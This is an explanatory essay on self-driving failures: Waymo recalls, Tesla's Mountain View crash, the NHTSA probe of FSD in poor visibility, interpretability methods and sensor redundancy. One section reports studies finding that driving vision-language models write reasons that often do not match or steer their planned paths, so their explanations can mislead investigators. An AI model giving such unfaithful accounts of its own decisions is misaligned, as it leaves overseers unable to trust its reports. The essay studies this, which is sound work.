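The second crash repeated the first because both cars ran the same software. The second car encountered the same unusual sight and made the same mistake before anyone at Waymo had time to correct it. Crashes rarely repeat this way with human drivers. The recall covered 444 vehicles, and Waymo had already updated their software by the time it filed the notice.

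The second recall came in June 2024 and covered 672 vehicles. On 21 May, an empty Waymo car on its way to collect a passenger in Phoenix drove into a wooden utility pole at about 8 mph while pulling over in an alley. The pole stood at road level on the edge of the alley, with no kerb in front of it.

In its filing, Waymo gave two causes that had to occur together. The perception software had given the pole a low "damage score", an estimate of how much harm the car would do or suffer by hitting an object. The map also showed no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface. Damage scores help keep a car from stopping needlessly for a plastic bag or an overhanging twig. But they also mean that a car can detect an object, locate it correctly, and still not stop for it.

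The fault was therefore partly in perception, which underestimated the damage that hitting the pole would do, and partly in the map, which was missing road edges. The planner chose a path through the pole because its inputs indicated little damage. An ordinary detection metric would have counted the pole as correctly detected. Waymo raised the damage score for poles and similar objects in an update and added the missing road edges to its map.

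## What happens when a system loses the lane or cannot see the road?

A driving system can also be wrong about the road itself. It may follow the wrong painted line, enter a closed lane, or keep driving at full speed after sunlight has washed out its cameras. In the best-documented cases, the software gave little or no warning, and one car sped up.

### Six seconds in Mountain View

On 23 March 2018, an Apple software engineer was driving to work on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which finds the lane markings with a forward camera and steers between them. The car was in a carpool lane, to the right of a left-hand exit lane. Where the two lanes separate, the white line between them splits in two around a widening triangle of empty tarmac called a gore. This gore was 630 feet (192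 metres) long and ended at a concrete barrier.

The timeline below comes from data stored in the car, as reported in the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

| Seconds before impact | Distance to the barrier | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 | More than 560 feet | 64 to 66 | The Tesla follows a sedan about 83 feet (25 metres) ahead |
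| 5.9 | 560 feet (171 metres) | 64 to 66 | Autosteer turns the steering wheel 5.6 degrees to the left |
| 3.9 | 375 feet (114 metres) | 61.9 | The Tesla is fully inside the gore. Cruise control no longer detects the sedan and starts to accelerate |
| 0 | 0 | 70.8 | The Tesla hits the barrier's crash cushion |

A dashcam in an oncoming car filmed the sedan continuing down the carpool lane while the Tesla travelled through the gore. Cruise control checks for a vehicle in the Tesla's own path, and there was none once that path ran through the gore. The lane error that had caused the wrong steering therefore also caused the wrong speed, as the car accelerated towards the 75 mph that the driver had set, on a road with a 65 mph limit. At impact, it had about 31% more kinetic energy than at 61.9 mph.

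None of the car's other safeguards intervened. Tesla had designed its collision warning and automatic emergency braking to recognise vehicles, not the crash cushion in front of a barrier. US government tests of such systems went no faster than 45 mph and used only vehicle-shaped targets. Autosteer normally displays a message when it gets too little data from its sensors, but it gave no alert. Its reminder to hold the wheel would have appeared only after the driver's hands had been off the wheel for three minutes, because the car had been following another vehicle on a divided highway.

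The car was 171 metres from the barrier when it steered left. At 65 mph, braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 60 metres, so the driver had nearly four seconds to start braking and avoid the crash. He neither braked nor steered. A game was active on his phone, and the NTSB concluded that it had probably distracted him. He died in hospital that afternoon.

In the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause. In Mountain View, it also named Autopilot's steering, perhaps because Autopilot had steered the car into danger, whereas the Fords had failed to avoid it. It criticised Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring too. A Toyota had crushed the crash cushion 11 days earlier at more than 75 mph, and the Toyota's driver survived. Nobody had repaired the cushion since, and the NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would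 most likely have survived if it had been repaired.

### What the investigators could not establish

The NTSB never found the exact reason Autosteer turned left. The line on the right of the gore, the true edge of the Tesla's lane, was worn and faded along its first half, while the line on the left was clearer. Tesla's engineers suspected that the software had briefly lost its estimate of the lane, or had picked up the stronger line on the left, or both. If the software mistook the left line for the edge of its lane, the middle of the lane it estimated would have shifted left as the two lines spread apart.

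The sun may have contributed. It was 6 degrees to the left of the camera's view and 26.5 degrees above the horizon. Investigators who drove the same stretch four days later, at about the same time of day, found only minor glare and could see the lines. But a camera can fail in light where a person can still see, and the NTSB could not determine how the sun affected Tesla's software.

The driver had encountered this fault before. Four days before the crash, he texted a friend that Autopilot had nearly made him hit the median "again". The car's data show that Autosteer turned left on 27 February and 19 March, apparently near the same gore, and that he steered back within two seconds each time. The data had no GPS positions, so investigators inferred the location from his daily routine. They checked only 15 days of morning commutes and may have missed other incidents. The error was not a one-off,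 but it is unclear from these incidents whether the paint or the sun caused it, because they and the crash all happened at about the same time of day.

It is unclear whether newer software would have helped. Tesla had released an update to its vision software nine days before the crash and had tried 13 times to send it to this car, but the connection was too poor. The NTSB's findings do not list the missing update as a factor. California later painted chevrons inside the gore. Tesla said they would have made no difference to the software in the crashed car but might help newer versions.

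In June 2018, Tesla added an immediate alert for drivers whose hands are off the wheel when the software detects unusual lane lines, or finds neither a valid lane nor a vehicle ahead. This is a sensible change because it makes doubt about the lane a reason to alert the driver. The NTSB could not say whether the alert would have prevented the crash. The software might have detected nothing unusual if it had mistaken the clearer line for the edge of its lane.

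### Thirteen Waymo cars in closed lanes

Despite their lidar, radar and detailed maps, Waymo's cars drove into freeway roadworks 13 times in the spring of 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of incidents. In Phoenix, cars did not recognise signs announcing closed ramps and drove past them into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into an adjacent lane that was closed for active construction.

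Elliot Slade, a passenger in the Bay Area, said the car "started freaking out" as it approached a merge, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Waymo says the May incidents happened because its software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Failing to recognise the zone is a perception error. Crossing a line of cones that the software has recognised, for instance to avoid a merging lorry, is a planning error. Waymo has not published how many of the seven cars made each error.

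A driving system can enter a closed lane even when its sensors have missed nothing. Lidar can register a cone, and a camera can record a closure sign, but the system must still infer from a row of separate cones that the whole lane behind them is closed. A planner that receives each cone as a small obstacle may find the gaps between them wide enough to drive through.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all those able to drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo's reports mention no crash or injury. The company updated the software between 16 and 29 June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. Waymo's amended report of 2 July lists the changes:

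- The software recognises freeway construction zones better and gives them more weight against other hazards.
- The car slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, and responds better to emergency vehicles there.
- Waymo's staff identify planned construction zones better and can give more remote assistance to a car that enters one.

Slowing down when the car suspects roadworks is the same remedy as slowing gently for a doubtful object. Better information about planned closures can also warn a car about roadworks before any sensor could detect them, and the Phoenix incidents involved planned closures. But Waymo wrote both reports, and neither gives test results for the new software. Neither report identifies which part of the software failed, so the recall is not evidence for or against training the parts jointly.

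### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

In Mountain View, the software misread lane lines that a human could see. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) concerns conditions that degrade the camera image. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened the investigation that October over four crashes, each of which happened after a Tesla using FSD entered sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused an injury.

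By March 2026, the count had reached nine crashes, still with one death, and NHTSA had upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. The alleged defect is in what the agency calls the degradation detection system, software that is supposed to recognise when the cameras cannot see well enough and warn the driver. Tesla developed it in 2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone.

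NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In material Tesla submitted, the agency found more crashes in which FSD missed the poor visibility or warned the driver too late to react. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These vehicles were in the car's path, unlike the sedan in Mountain View.

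At 60 mph, a car covers 27 metres a second, so a warning that comes just before impact leaves the driver no time to brake. NHTSA suspects that some drivers did not know FSD had reached its limits, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA seven months later, and began developing an update to the detection system the day after reporting it. NHTSA records these dates but does not claim that the report prompted the update. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is a weak defence, since the update would apparently not have changed the other six, and "affected" does not mean "prevented". In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

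Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling kept it from consistently identifying all such crashes. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting, so nine is probably a minimum. The agency was also reviewing six more recent incidents. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit, notes that Tesla filed many crash reports several months or more after the crashes.

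### The radar document and the open questions

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, due by 12 August. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA also asks Tesla to explain public statements such as "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". It asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the software miss more real hazards. NHTSA's summary of the closed investigation into sudden braking did not examine that trade-off.

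The NHTSA request that drew the most attention was for the tests, internal messages and technical reports behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Its contents are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that it almost certainly shows radar catching hazards that cameras miss. The document's title does suggest this, but does not show how often radar helped or whether Tesla's engineers agreed with the document.

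Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has publicly argued the opposite. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, he wrote that Tesla turned off radar because vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. In private messages that Electrek published, he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice.

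NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. In early December 2026, the case still appeared to be open, with no recall announced and no public reply from Tesla to the July letter.

### Which software was driving?

It is unclear from the public record whether these crashes involved end-to-end software. Tesla's single-network version 12 reportedly dates from early 2024, so the car in the fatal crash of November 2023 was very probably running the older rule-based code. The software versions in the other eight crashes are less certain. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the FSD version in each crash, but the agency has not published a list of versions.

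Even a complete list would not show that either architecture was at fault. The alleged defect is in the software that judges visibility, which may be separate from the software that drives. NHTSA's questions suggest that it is a classifier with its own training data and cut-off point, because the agency asks for both, along with counts of correct and false detections. Engineers could add such a monitor to a modular or an end-to-end system, and a badly chosen cut-off would delay the warning in either. The crashes are therefore evidence about Tesla's cameras and visibility monitor, but they provide very little evidence for choosing between the two designs.

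### How much an empty road is worth

In each of these failures, the software found no hazard, or no sign of a closure, and the car drove as though there were none. How safe that is depends on how likely the software was to find a hazard if one existed.

Let p be the chance that a stopped vehicle lies ahead, and d the chance that the software detects it if it does. If the software reports nothing, the chance that a vehicle is there anyway is

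p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p),

leaving false alarms aside. Suppose p is 1 in 1,000. In clear air, with d at 99%, an empty report leaves a chance of about 1 in 100,000 that a vehicle is there. If glare cuts d to 30%, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,400, which is 70 times higher. The object list is empty in both cases, so the planner also needs an up-to-date estimate of d.

Suppose fog prevents the cameras from detecting a stopped car more than 50 metres away, and the system needs half a second before the brakes act. Setting the stopping distance vt + v²/2a equal to 50 metres, with a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, gives a top safe speed of 23 metres per second, or 52 mph. A car doing 70 mph would hit the stopped vehicle at about 50 mph. Software that estimates how far the cameras can see can slow the car before an obstacle comes into view, instead of first reacting when the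 obstacle is already too close.

This calculation requires the greatest distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and NHTSA has asked Tesla for them.

### Why end-to-end training cannot recover a lost image

A camera pixel measures light by collecting electric charge, and it can hold only a limited amount. Once bright light fills it, the pixel gives its maximum reading however much more light arrives. If sunlight fills every pixel where a pedestrian would appear, the camera produces the same image with or without the pedestrian. A network that receives the same image, and the same information from other sources, will plan the same path in both cases, or choose each path with the same probability if it picks among them at random.

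Here the recorded data contain no information about the pedestrian, which is the extreme case of the data-processing inequality. End-to-end training cannot recover that information because it changes only how the network processes the data.

Training a network to copy human drivers does not solve the problem of glare hiding a pedestrian from the cameras, even though the driver may have seen the pedestrian. A person sits in a different place from the cameras and can lower a sun visor, so some recordings will pair a washed-out image with hard braking. Suppose drivers braked at 7 metres per second squared in 1 of every 100 moments when the image was washed out, and held their speed in the rest. A network trained to minimise squared error would learn the average, braking at 0.07 metres per second squared every time, which would barely slow the car. A network that assigns probabilities to different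 paths would give hard braking a probability of 1% and usually drive on.

Training can help when the data still contain a trace of the hazard. The camera may have recorded the pedestrian a second before the glare began, and a network with memory could use that. Some detail may also survive in the sensor's raw readings but disappear when software turns them into an ordinary picture. Tesla may be using those raw readings in the "direct photon-counting" it announced in April 2025. According to NHTSA, Tesla said that this eliminates the loss of performance in glare, and NHTSA has asked for the test results. Even raw readings could not recover detail from a pixel that was already full, or light that fog had scattered before it reached the lens.

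A network can also learn to recognise that its view is poor. A large white patch or a loss of contrast is visible in the image even when a pedestrian is not, and a car that recognises it can slow down and alert the driver early. But ordinary driving data do little to teach this. Most drivers hold their speed through glare and come out safely, so a network that does the same will usually match the recorded driver. Engineers have to add examples in which poor visibility calls for caution, or penalise the system in simulation for driving too fast to stop within the distance it can see.

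In Mountain View, by contrast, the camera probably recorded what the software needed, since investigators could see the lines from the road. An end-to-end system trained on many drives past that gore might have learned to keep right, because nearly every driver does. Such a system might also have learned to respond to the cones and signs in the Waymo case, although recordings of closed ramps are rarer.

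## Can engineers find out why a system failed, and fix it?

Waymo's reports on the closed freeway lanes do not identify which part of the software failed, so outsiders cannot judge whether the repair addresses the fault. In driving, interpretability is how well people can trace a car's behaviour to a cause in its software. Engineers need it to find the faulty part and repair it without breaking something else. Without it, regulators have only the company's word that the fault is fixed.

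### What a modular log can settle

A modular pipeline can save the output of every stage as the car drives. After a crash, engineers can replay the recording and correct one output at a time. Suppose the car in the city street example hits the pedestrian. Engineers replace the recorded object list with a hand-labelled one and run prediction and planning again. If the car now brakes in time, the object list was at fault. If it doesn't, they correct the forecast and then look at the planner. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call this ability to pinpoint a malfunctioning module the main advantage of the modular design.

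The method works only if the car saved the right data. Uber's test car in Tempe did, but the Ford in San Antonio did not.

Replay can also fail to identify a single faulty stage. Suppose the specification allows perception 0.5 seconds to report a pedestrian and the later stages 0.4 seconds to apply the brakes. If each takes its full allowance, the total delay is 0.9 seconds, which is 0.1 seconds too long for the car to stop in time. It hits the pedestrian at about 15 km/h even though every stage met its specification. Speeding up either perception or the later stages by 0.1 seconds would have prevented the crash, so the fault is in how the specification divides the time.

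Ullrich and colleagues explain that engineers like fixed interfaces because a team can check each module against its own specification and later replace it without checking the whole system again. They expect this to stop working as modules come to depend on each other, for instance when the car's plan depends on its forecast of another driver's behaviour and that forecast depends on the plan. The modules together may then produce bad driving even if every value passed between them meets its specification.

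### The school-bus fault

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. In Texas and many other places, drivers must stop while the bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm. Waymo's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), where the cause appears in the description of the defect, though the field for it is blank.

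By that account, the cars detected the bus and stopped or were stopping for it, but then set off again too early. Waymo's software has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In some encounters, the software calculated that the waiting car might be blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it out of the way.

Those features had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. It appeared only with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. This made the software conclude more readily that the car was blocking someone. The prediction update had exposed a flaw in an older rule, a kind of fault that checking modules separately tends to miss. Waymo has not published what changed in the predictions, or whether the new method was a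 learned one.

Waymo's first known case of the fault was on 22 September. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, and on 30 October a company committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo's system is partly trained end-to-end, so it is not a purely modular pipeline, but the priority rule was a separate piece of software that engineers could find and change.

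### Reading a network's objects and attention

An end-to-end system may have no object list to check. Auxiliary perception supervision trains the network to output boxes and lanes that engineers can inspect, but the system may not use them to drive. TransFuser's waypoints, for example, do not depend on the boxes it draws, so a missing box around a pedestrian would not explain why the car failed to brake. A correctly placed box would not rule out a perception error either, because the part of the network that chooses the path might still have lost the information about the pedestrian.

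Researchers can find out whether an internal signal affects the path only by altering the signal and seeing whether the path changes. Yin and colleagues did this by blanking out modules of a UniAD-like system. Jeon and colleagues corrected a mistaken forecast inside the network, which is about as close as an end-to-end system comes to the replay test on a modular log. To do this, engineers have to know which internal signal to correct.

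Some planners output a cost map, which assigns a predicted cost to being at each place at each moment, and the car takes whichever of many candidate paths has the lowest cost. Engineers can inspect the same map the planner uses to choose the path. If the map shows a low cost where the pedestrian was standing, that explains why the car drove there, but not why the cost was low.

Attention and saliency maps instead highlight the parts of an image that most affected the network's calculations. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn list three ways to score a map against a labelled object. Suppose a labelled pedestrian covers 400 pixels and the map highlights 1,000, of which 300 are on the pedestrian. The map then covers 75% of the pedestrian, 30% of the highlighted area is on the pedestrian, and the overlap is 27% of the total area covered by the pedestrian, the highlighting or both.

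One driving system adds a term to the training loss that rewards the network's feature maps for responding to different parts of the image. In the CARLA simulator, this made the maps sharper and reduced traffic infractions compared with the same network without it. The term may have caused these two improvements separately, because it changes what the network learns as well as how readable its maps are. Also, a map that highlights a pedestrian shows only that the network responded to that part of the image, and the response may not have affected the braking.

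Some saliency maps also look convincing regardless of what the network has learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained parameters of image classifiers with random ones, and some popular saliency methods produced nearly the same maps as before, which mostly traced edges. Attention maps are more useful for suggesting hypotheses that engineers can test by experiment, for instance by masking the distant places that a planner attends to, as Holtz and colleagues did.

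### Taking an object out of the picture

A more direct test is to edit the scene and run the system again. If the car slows for a cyclist, engineers erase the cyclist from the video and check whether the car still slows.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested three models that write a reason before producing a path. They traced the object named in the model's reason in every frame, used an image generator to replace it and its shadow and reflections with background, and ran the model again. Between 104 and 164 objects per model passed their quality checks. In the new runs, none of the written reasons cited the erased object, but the path did not always change. Alpamayo-1.5, a successor to NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, first wrote that it was moving right around a stopped truck. Without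 the truck, it wrote that it was moving left for a different vehicle, but planned roughly the same path.

Manalu and colleagues do not report how often that happened. Their method also starts from objects mentioned in the model's output, whereas many crashes involve an object that was not mentioned. After a car failed to detect a pedestrian, it would be more useful to edit the images to make the pedestrian easier to detect. Engineers could brighten the pedestrian's clothing or remove the parked vans until the car braked, and so learn what had hidden the person from the network. However, the network may react to traces of the editing.

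### Do the written reasons steer the car?

Written reasoning, such as "slowing for the pedestrian", seems the easiest of these tools to read, but the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that it may be a rationalisation produced alongside the path without influencing it.

Manalu and colleagues tested this by leaving the camera images alone and editing the text. They deleted a model's reason, replaced its decision with one from another scene, or had a language model rewrite it as a different decision. Then they let the model produce a path from the edited text. Any change of wording can disturb a path a little, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

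effect of an edit = D(path after edit, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path),

where D is the average distance between two paths. For scale, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. The figures below are in metres.

| Model | Reason deleted | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
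| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

The paths of ORION and AutoVLA depended more on whether there was any text than on its meaning. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to meaning. Its largest response, to a rewritten decision, was about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras and moved the end of its path by about 2 metres on average. In the city street example, braking and driving on lead to positions 28 metres apart after three seconds, so text that controlled the car should have a much larger effect in scenes like this. Many of the edited decisions were only small sideways movements, which lowers the average.

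A low figure isn't necessarily bad for safety. If the cameras show a pedestrian but someone has altered the text to read that the road is clear, the car should ignore the text. But then an investigator can't rely on the text to explain the car's path.

The same study checked whether unedited reasons matched the paths. When AutoVLA's text said the car would go left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset and 66 of 74 from another. The text and path agreed in only 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, no better than chance. The test may understate their agreement, since a car that edges left on a road bending right can still end up to the right of its initial heading. Although AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, changing the meaning of the text moved the path very little. Both probably followed from the same images and route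 instruction, so a matching explanation is poor evidence that the explanation affected the path.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models what was affecting the car, for example whether it would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best score was 70.6%, from a general-purpose model not trained to drive; guessing would give 45.8%. Alpamayo-1.5, built on a related model, scored 36.9%, perhaps partly because the test marks any answer its software can't parse as wrong. Across the models, the correlation between these scores and the error in the planned path was −0.1. With only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so there is only weak support for the paper's finding that the two are unrelated.

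They also gave a few models contradictory reasons in a single scene. Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change, which is compatible with the small average effect that Manalu and colleagues measured over hundreds of scenes.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) suggests that models plan the path largely from the written information they receive along with the images, such as the car's recent motion. When the researchers falsified this information, OpenAI's GPT-4o still described the scene correctly but planned a path that fitted the false information. This is the same shortcut found on nuScenes, except that the model also gives a fluent explanation. Engineers who read only the explanation would conclude that the model had understood the scene and would look for the fault in the wrong place.

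### Changing a rule or retraining a network

Once engineers know the cause, a hand-written rule is easier to repair. Waymo changed its software so that clearing the way for other vehicles no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Anyone at the company can read the new rule, and engineers can test whether the car obeys it whenever the software has recognised the signals.

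Most rules are written to prevent one problem but can cause another, as Uber's braking delay and Cruise's pull-over rule did. Waymo's cars had a good reason to avoid blocking buses, and now that they wait in more situations, they will sometimes wait when they should move. The advantage of a rule is that engineers can list the situations in which it applies and check each one.

If a network trained end-to-end fails to stay stopped for a school bus, engineers have to retrain it, because no single line of code controls that behaviour. They collect recordings of the situation, or generate them in simulation, and add them to the training data. This usually reduces the error without eliminating it, as Zheng and colleagues found with difficult manoeuvres. Retraining also adjusts parameters that the network uses in other situations, so its behaviour may change at a junction with no school bus.

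An average score can hide what retraining changed. If the old version passes 9,800 of 10,000 simulated scenarios and the retrained one passes 9,850, retraining may have fixed 50 scenarios and broken none, or fixed 150 and broken 100. Machine-learning researchers call the newly failed scenarios negative flips. A careful team counts them separately and looks for what they have in common, but it can only find them in scenarios that someone thought to include.

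Modular systems face the same risk whenever a team replaces a module. Waymo's change to its prediction method, presumably meant as an improvement, caused the school-bus fault. In a modular system, however, engineers can put the old module back or compare both versions' outputs at the interface, which narrows the search for the cause.

Companies sometimes reduce the risk from a fault before a repair is ready. Waymo recalled its software in 2026 because a car might slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road. According to NHTSA, the remedy was still under development, so Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps in the meantime. These measures work for both modular and end-to-end systems, and engineers can take them without fully understanding the fault.

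### Did the school-bus fix work?

Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of no collisions but linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour, the last on 14 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service around schools.

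By mid-January, the Austin school district had counted 24 violations, including some after the update, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another case on 25 March.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether a recall fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that the agency is keeping the total confidential, and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

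It is hard to tell from "most" whether the cars improved. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and roughly 35 weeks of school passed between then and the query. If incidents had continued at the same rate, about 80% would have come after the fix, and more than that as Waymo's fleet grew. A bare majority would therefore mean that the rate had fallen a good deal, but also that the cars were still passing stopped buses, which the recall was supposed to end.

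Showing that a fix works takes many encounters with the situation that caused the failure. Suppose Waymo's cars had wrongly passed one stopped school bus in 500, and the company wanted 95% confidence that the new rate was below one in 5,000. It would need about 15,000 encounters in a row without a violation. Engineers can simulate these encounters, but only the kinds they already know about.

Waymo has published a cause for the original behaviour, but nobody has published one for the incidents after the fix as a group. Finding it is one purpose of NHTSA's query. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one of these incidents in some detail. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The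 car then sent a query to Waymo's remote staff about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

The agent's wrong answer does not settle the cause. The software may have asked because it could not read the lights, which would be a weakness in perception, or because Waymo had set it to ask whenever it met a school bus. It also allowed one mistaken answer to release the car while the stop arms were still out. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo mentions collecting data with the school district on various light patterns and conditions, so recognising the signals may have been part of the problem, though the company has not said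 so.

NHTSA has asked Waymo more about its cars' behaviour than about their design. In a December letter, NHTSA (2025) asked how the system performed around stopped school buses and whether it could follow the traffic laws that apply to them. In a separate case, after a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, NHTSA asked for the exact software version involved in each incident. With software versions and logs, the agency could sort the later school-bus cases by cause. If the rule about blocking priority vehicles made the car move again, the fix failed. If the car misread the lights or a remote agent gave a wrong answer, the recall fixed one fault but left another that it did not describe.

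In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman asks whether a company with documented proof that its cars are breaking a traffic law should keep them on the road while it looks for the cause. Austin's schools had asked Waymo to stay off the streets only during the hours when school buses were running.

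## What protects people when perception is wrong?

Engineers can fix only the faults they know about, so a car also needs safeguards that still work when perception misses a pedestrian. These include another sensor, a checker that can apply the brakes, a limit on where the car drives, and a person ready to take over. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that in a car without a human driver, an AI component must either never make an error or have a monitor that detects its errors and prevents a catastrophe. Because nobody expects an AI component to be free of errors, safety depends on the monitor.

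### Two sensors that fail together

Suppose a car has a camera channel and a radar channel, each able to detect a stopped vehicle alone, and each misses one in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same vehicle once in 100 million encounters (10,000 × 10,000).

Real channels share some causes of failure. Reliability engineers often model this with a number β, the share of each channel's failures that come from a cause which defeats both channels at once. If p is each channel's failure rate,

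P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

Suppose each of two channels fails 1 time in 10,000 (p), and 1% of those failures (β) have a shared cause that disables both. Both channels then fail from a shared cause one time in a million, and by coincidence about one time in 100 million. The pair fails about 100 times as often as two independent channels would. A third channel with the same weakness would barely help, because it would reduce only the coincidental failures.

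Weather can cause both channels to fail together. Suppose each channel misses one vehicle in 100 in fog and none in clear air, and the car meets 1% of its vehicles in fog. Each channel's average miss rate is then 1 in 10,000. Even if the two miss independently within the fog, both miss the same vehicle in one of every 10,000 foggy encounters, or one in a million encounters overall. A team that multiplied the two average rates would underestimate this joint rate by a factor of 100, so it has to measure miss rates separately for each condition. Training data can also be a common cause, since two networks that learned from the same labelled images may both miss an overturned trailer.

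The benefit also depends on how the software combines the channels. If the car brakes when either channel reports an obstacle, its miss rate is the product of the two channels' miss rates, but its false alarm rate is their sum. With one false alarm per 100 hours from each channel, the car would brake unnecessarily about once every 50 hours. If it brakes only when both channels agree, false alarms nearly disappear, but the car misses about one vehicle in 5,000. Ford's emergency braking favored agreement between channels, and the NTSB thinks this may be why a last-moment radar echo from the stopped car in Philadelphia did not trigger it.

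### Cameras alone, or several kinds of sensor

In August 2025, Elon Musk wrote on X that lidar and radar reduce safety through "sensor contention." He asked which one "wins" if they disagree with the cameras.

A car that responded to every radar echo would brake for bridges, but engineers don't have to decide in advance which sensor to trust. When two sensors measure the same distance, the standard method weights each measurement by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. If a camera measures the distance to a lorry as 50 metres, give or take 5, and radar measures it as 48 metres, give or take 0.5, the combined estimate is 48.02 metres.

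The decision is harder when one sensor reports an object and the other reports nothing. Suppose again that one stretch of road in 1,000 has a stopped vehicle on it, and that the camera detects such a vehicle 99% of the time in clear air and 30% of the time in glare. Suppose also that the radar returns an echo from 90% of stopped vehicles and a misleading echo from 5% of empty stretches. If the radar reports something and the camera doesn't, the chance that a vehicle is there is about 1 in 5,600 in clear air and 1 in 80 in glare. The car should therefore drive on in clear air and slow down in glare. The answer to Musk's question depends on how well the camera can see at that moment. A camera-only car also has to estimate this to choose a safe speed, and NHTSA suspects that Tesla's software got the estimate wrong in the poor-visibility crashes.

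Tesla has better arguments for relying on cameras than sensor contention, including their low price and the fact that people can drive by sight alone. The price argument has weakened, because the Chinese manufacturer Hesai announced in late 2024 that it would sell a lidar for under $200. In China, XPeng has dropped lidar from recent models, while Huawei's more advanced systems keep it.

There is little evidence from the road for or against adding sensors. Tesla stopped fitting radar to its North American Model 3 and Model Y cars in May 2021, and many of the cars in NHTSA's sudden-braking investigation were built after that, so removing radar did not end false alarms. But Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes with cameras, radar and lidar all working, and lidar barely improved TransFuser's score on the NAVSIM benchmark.

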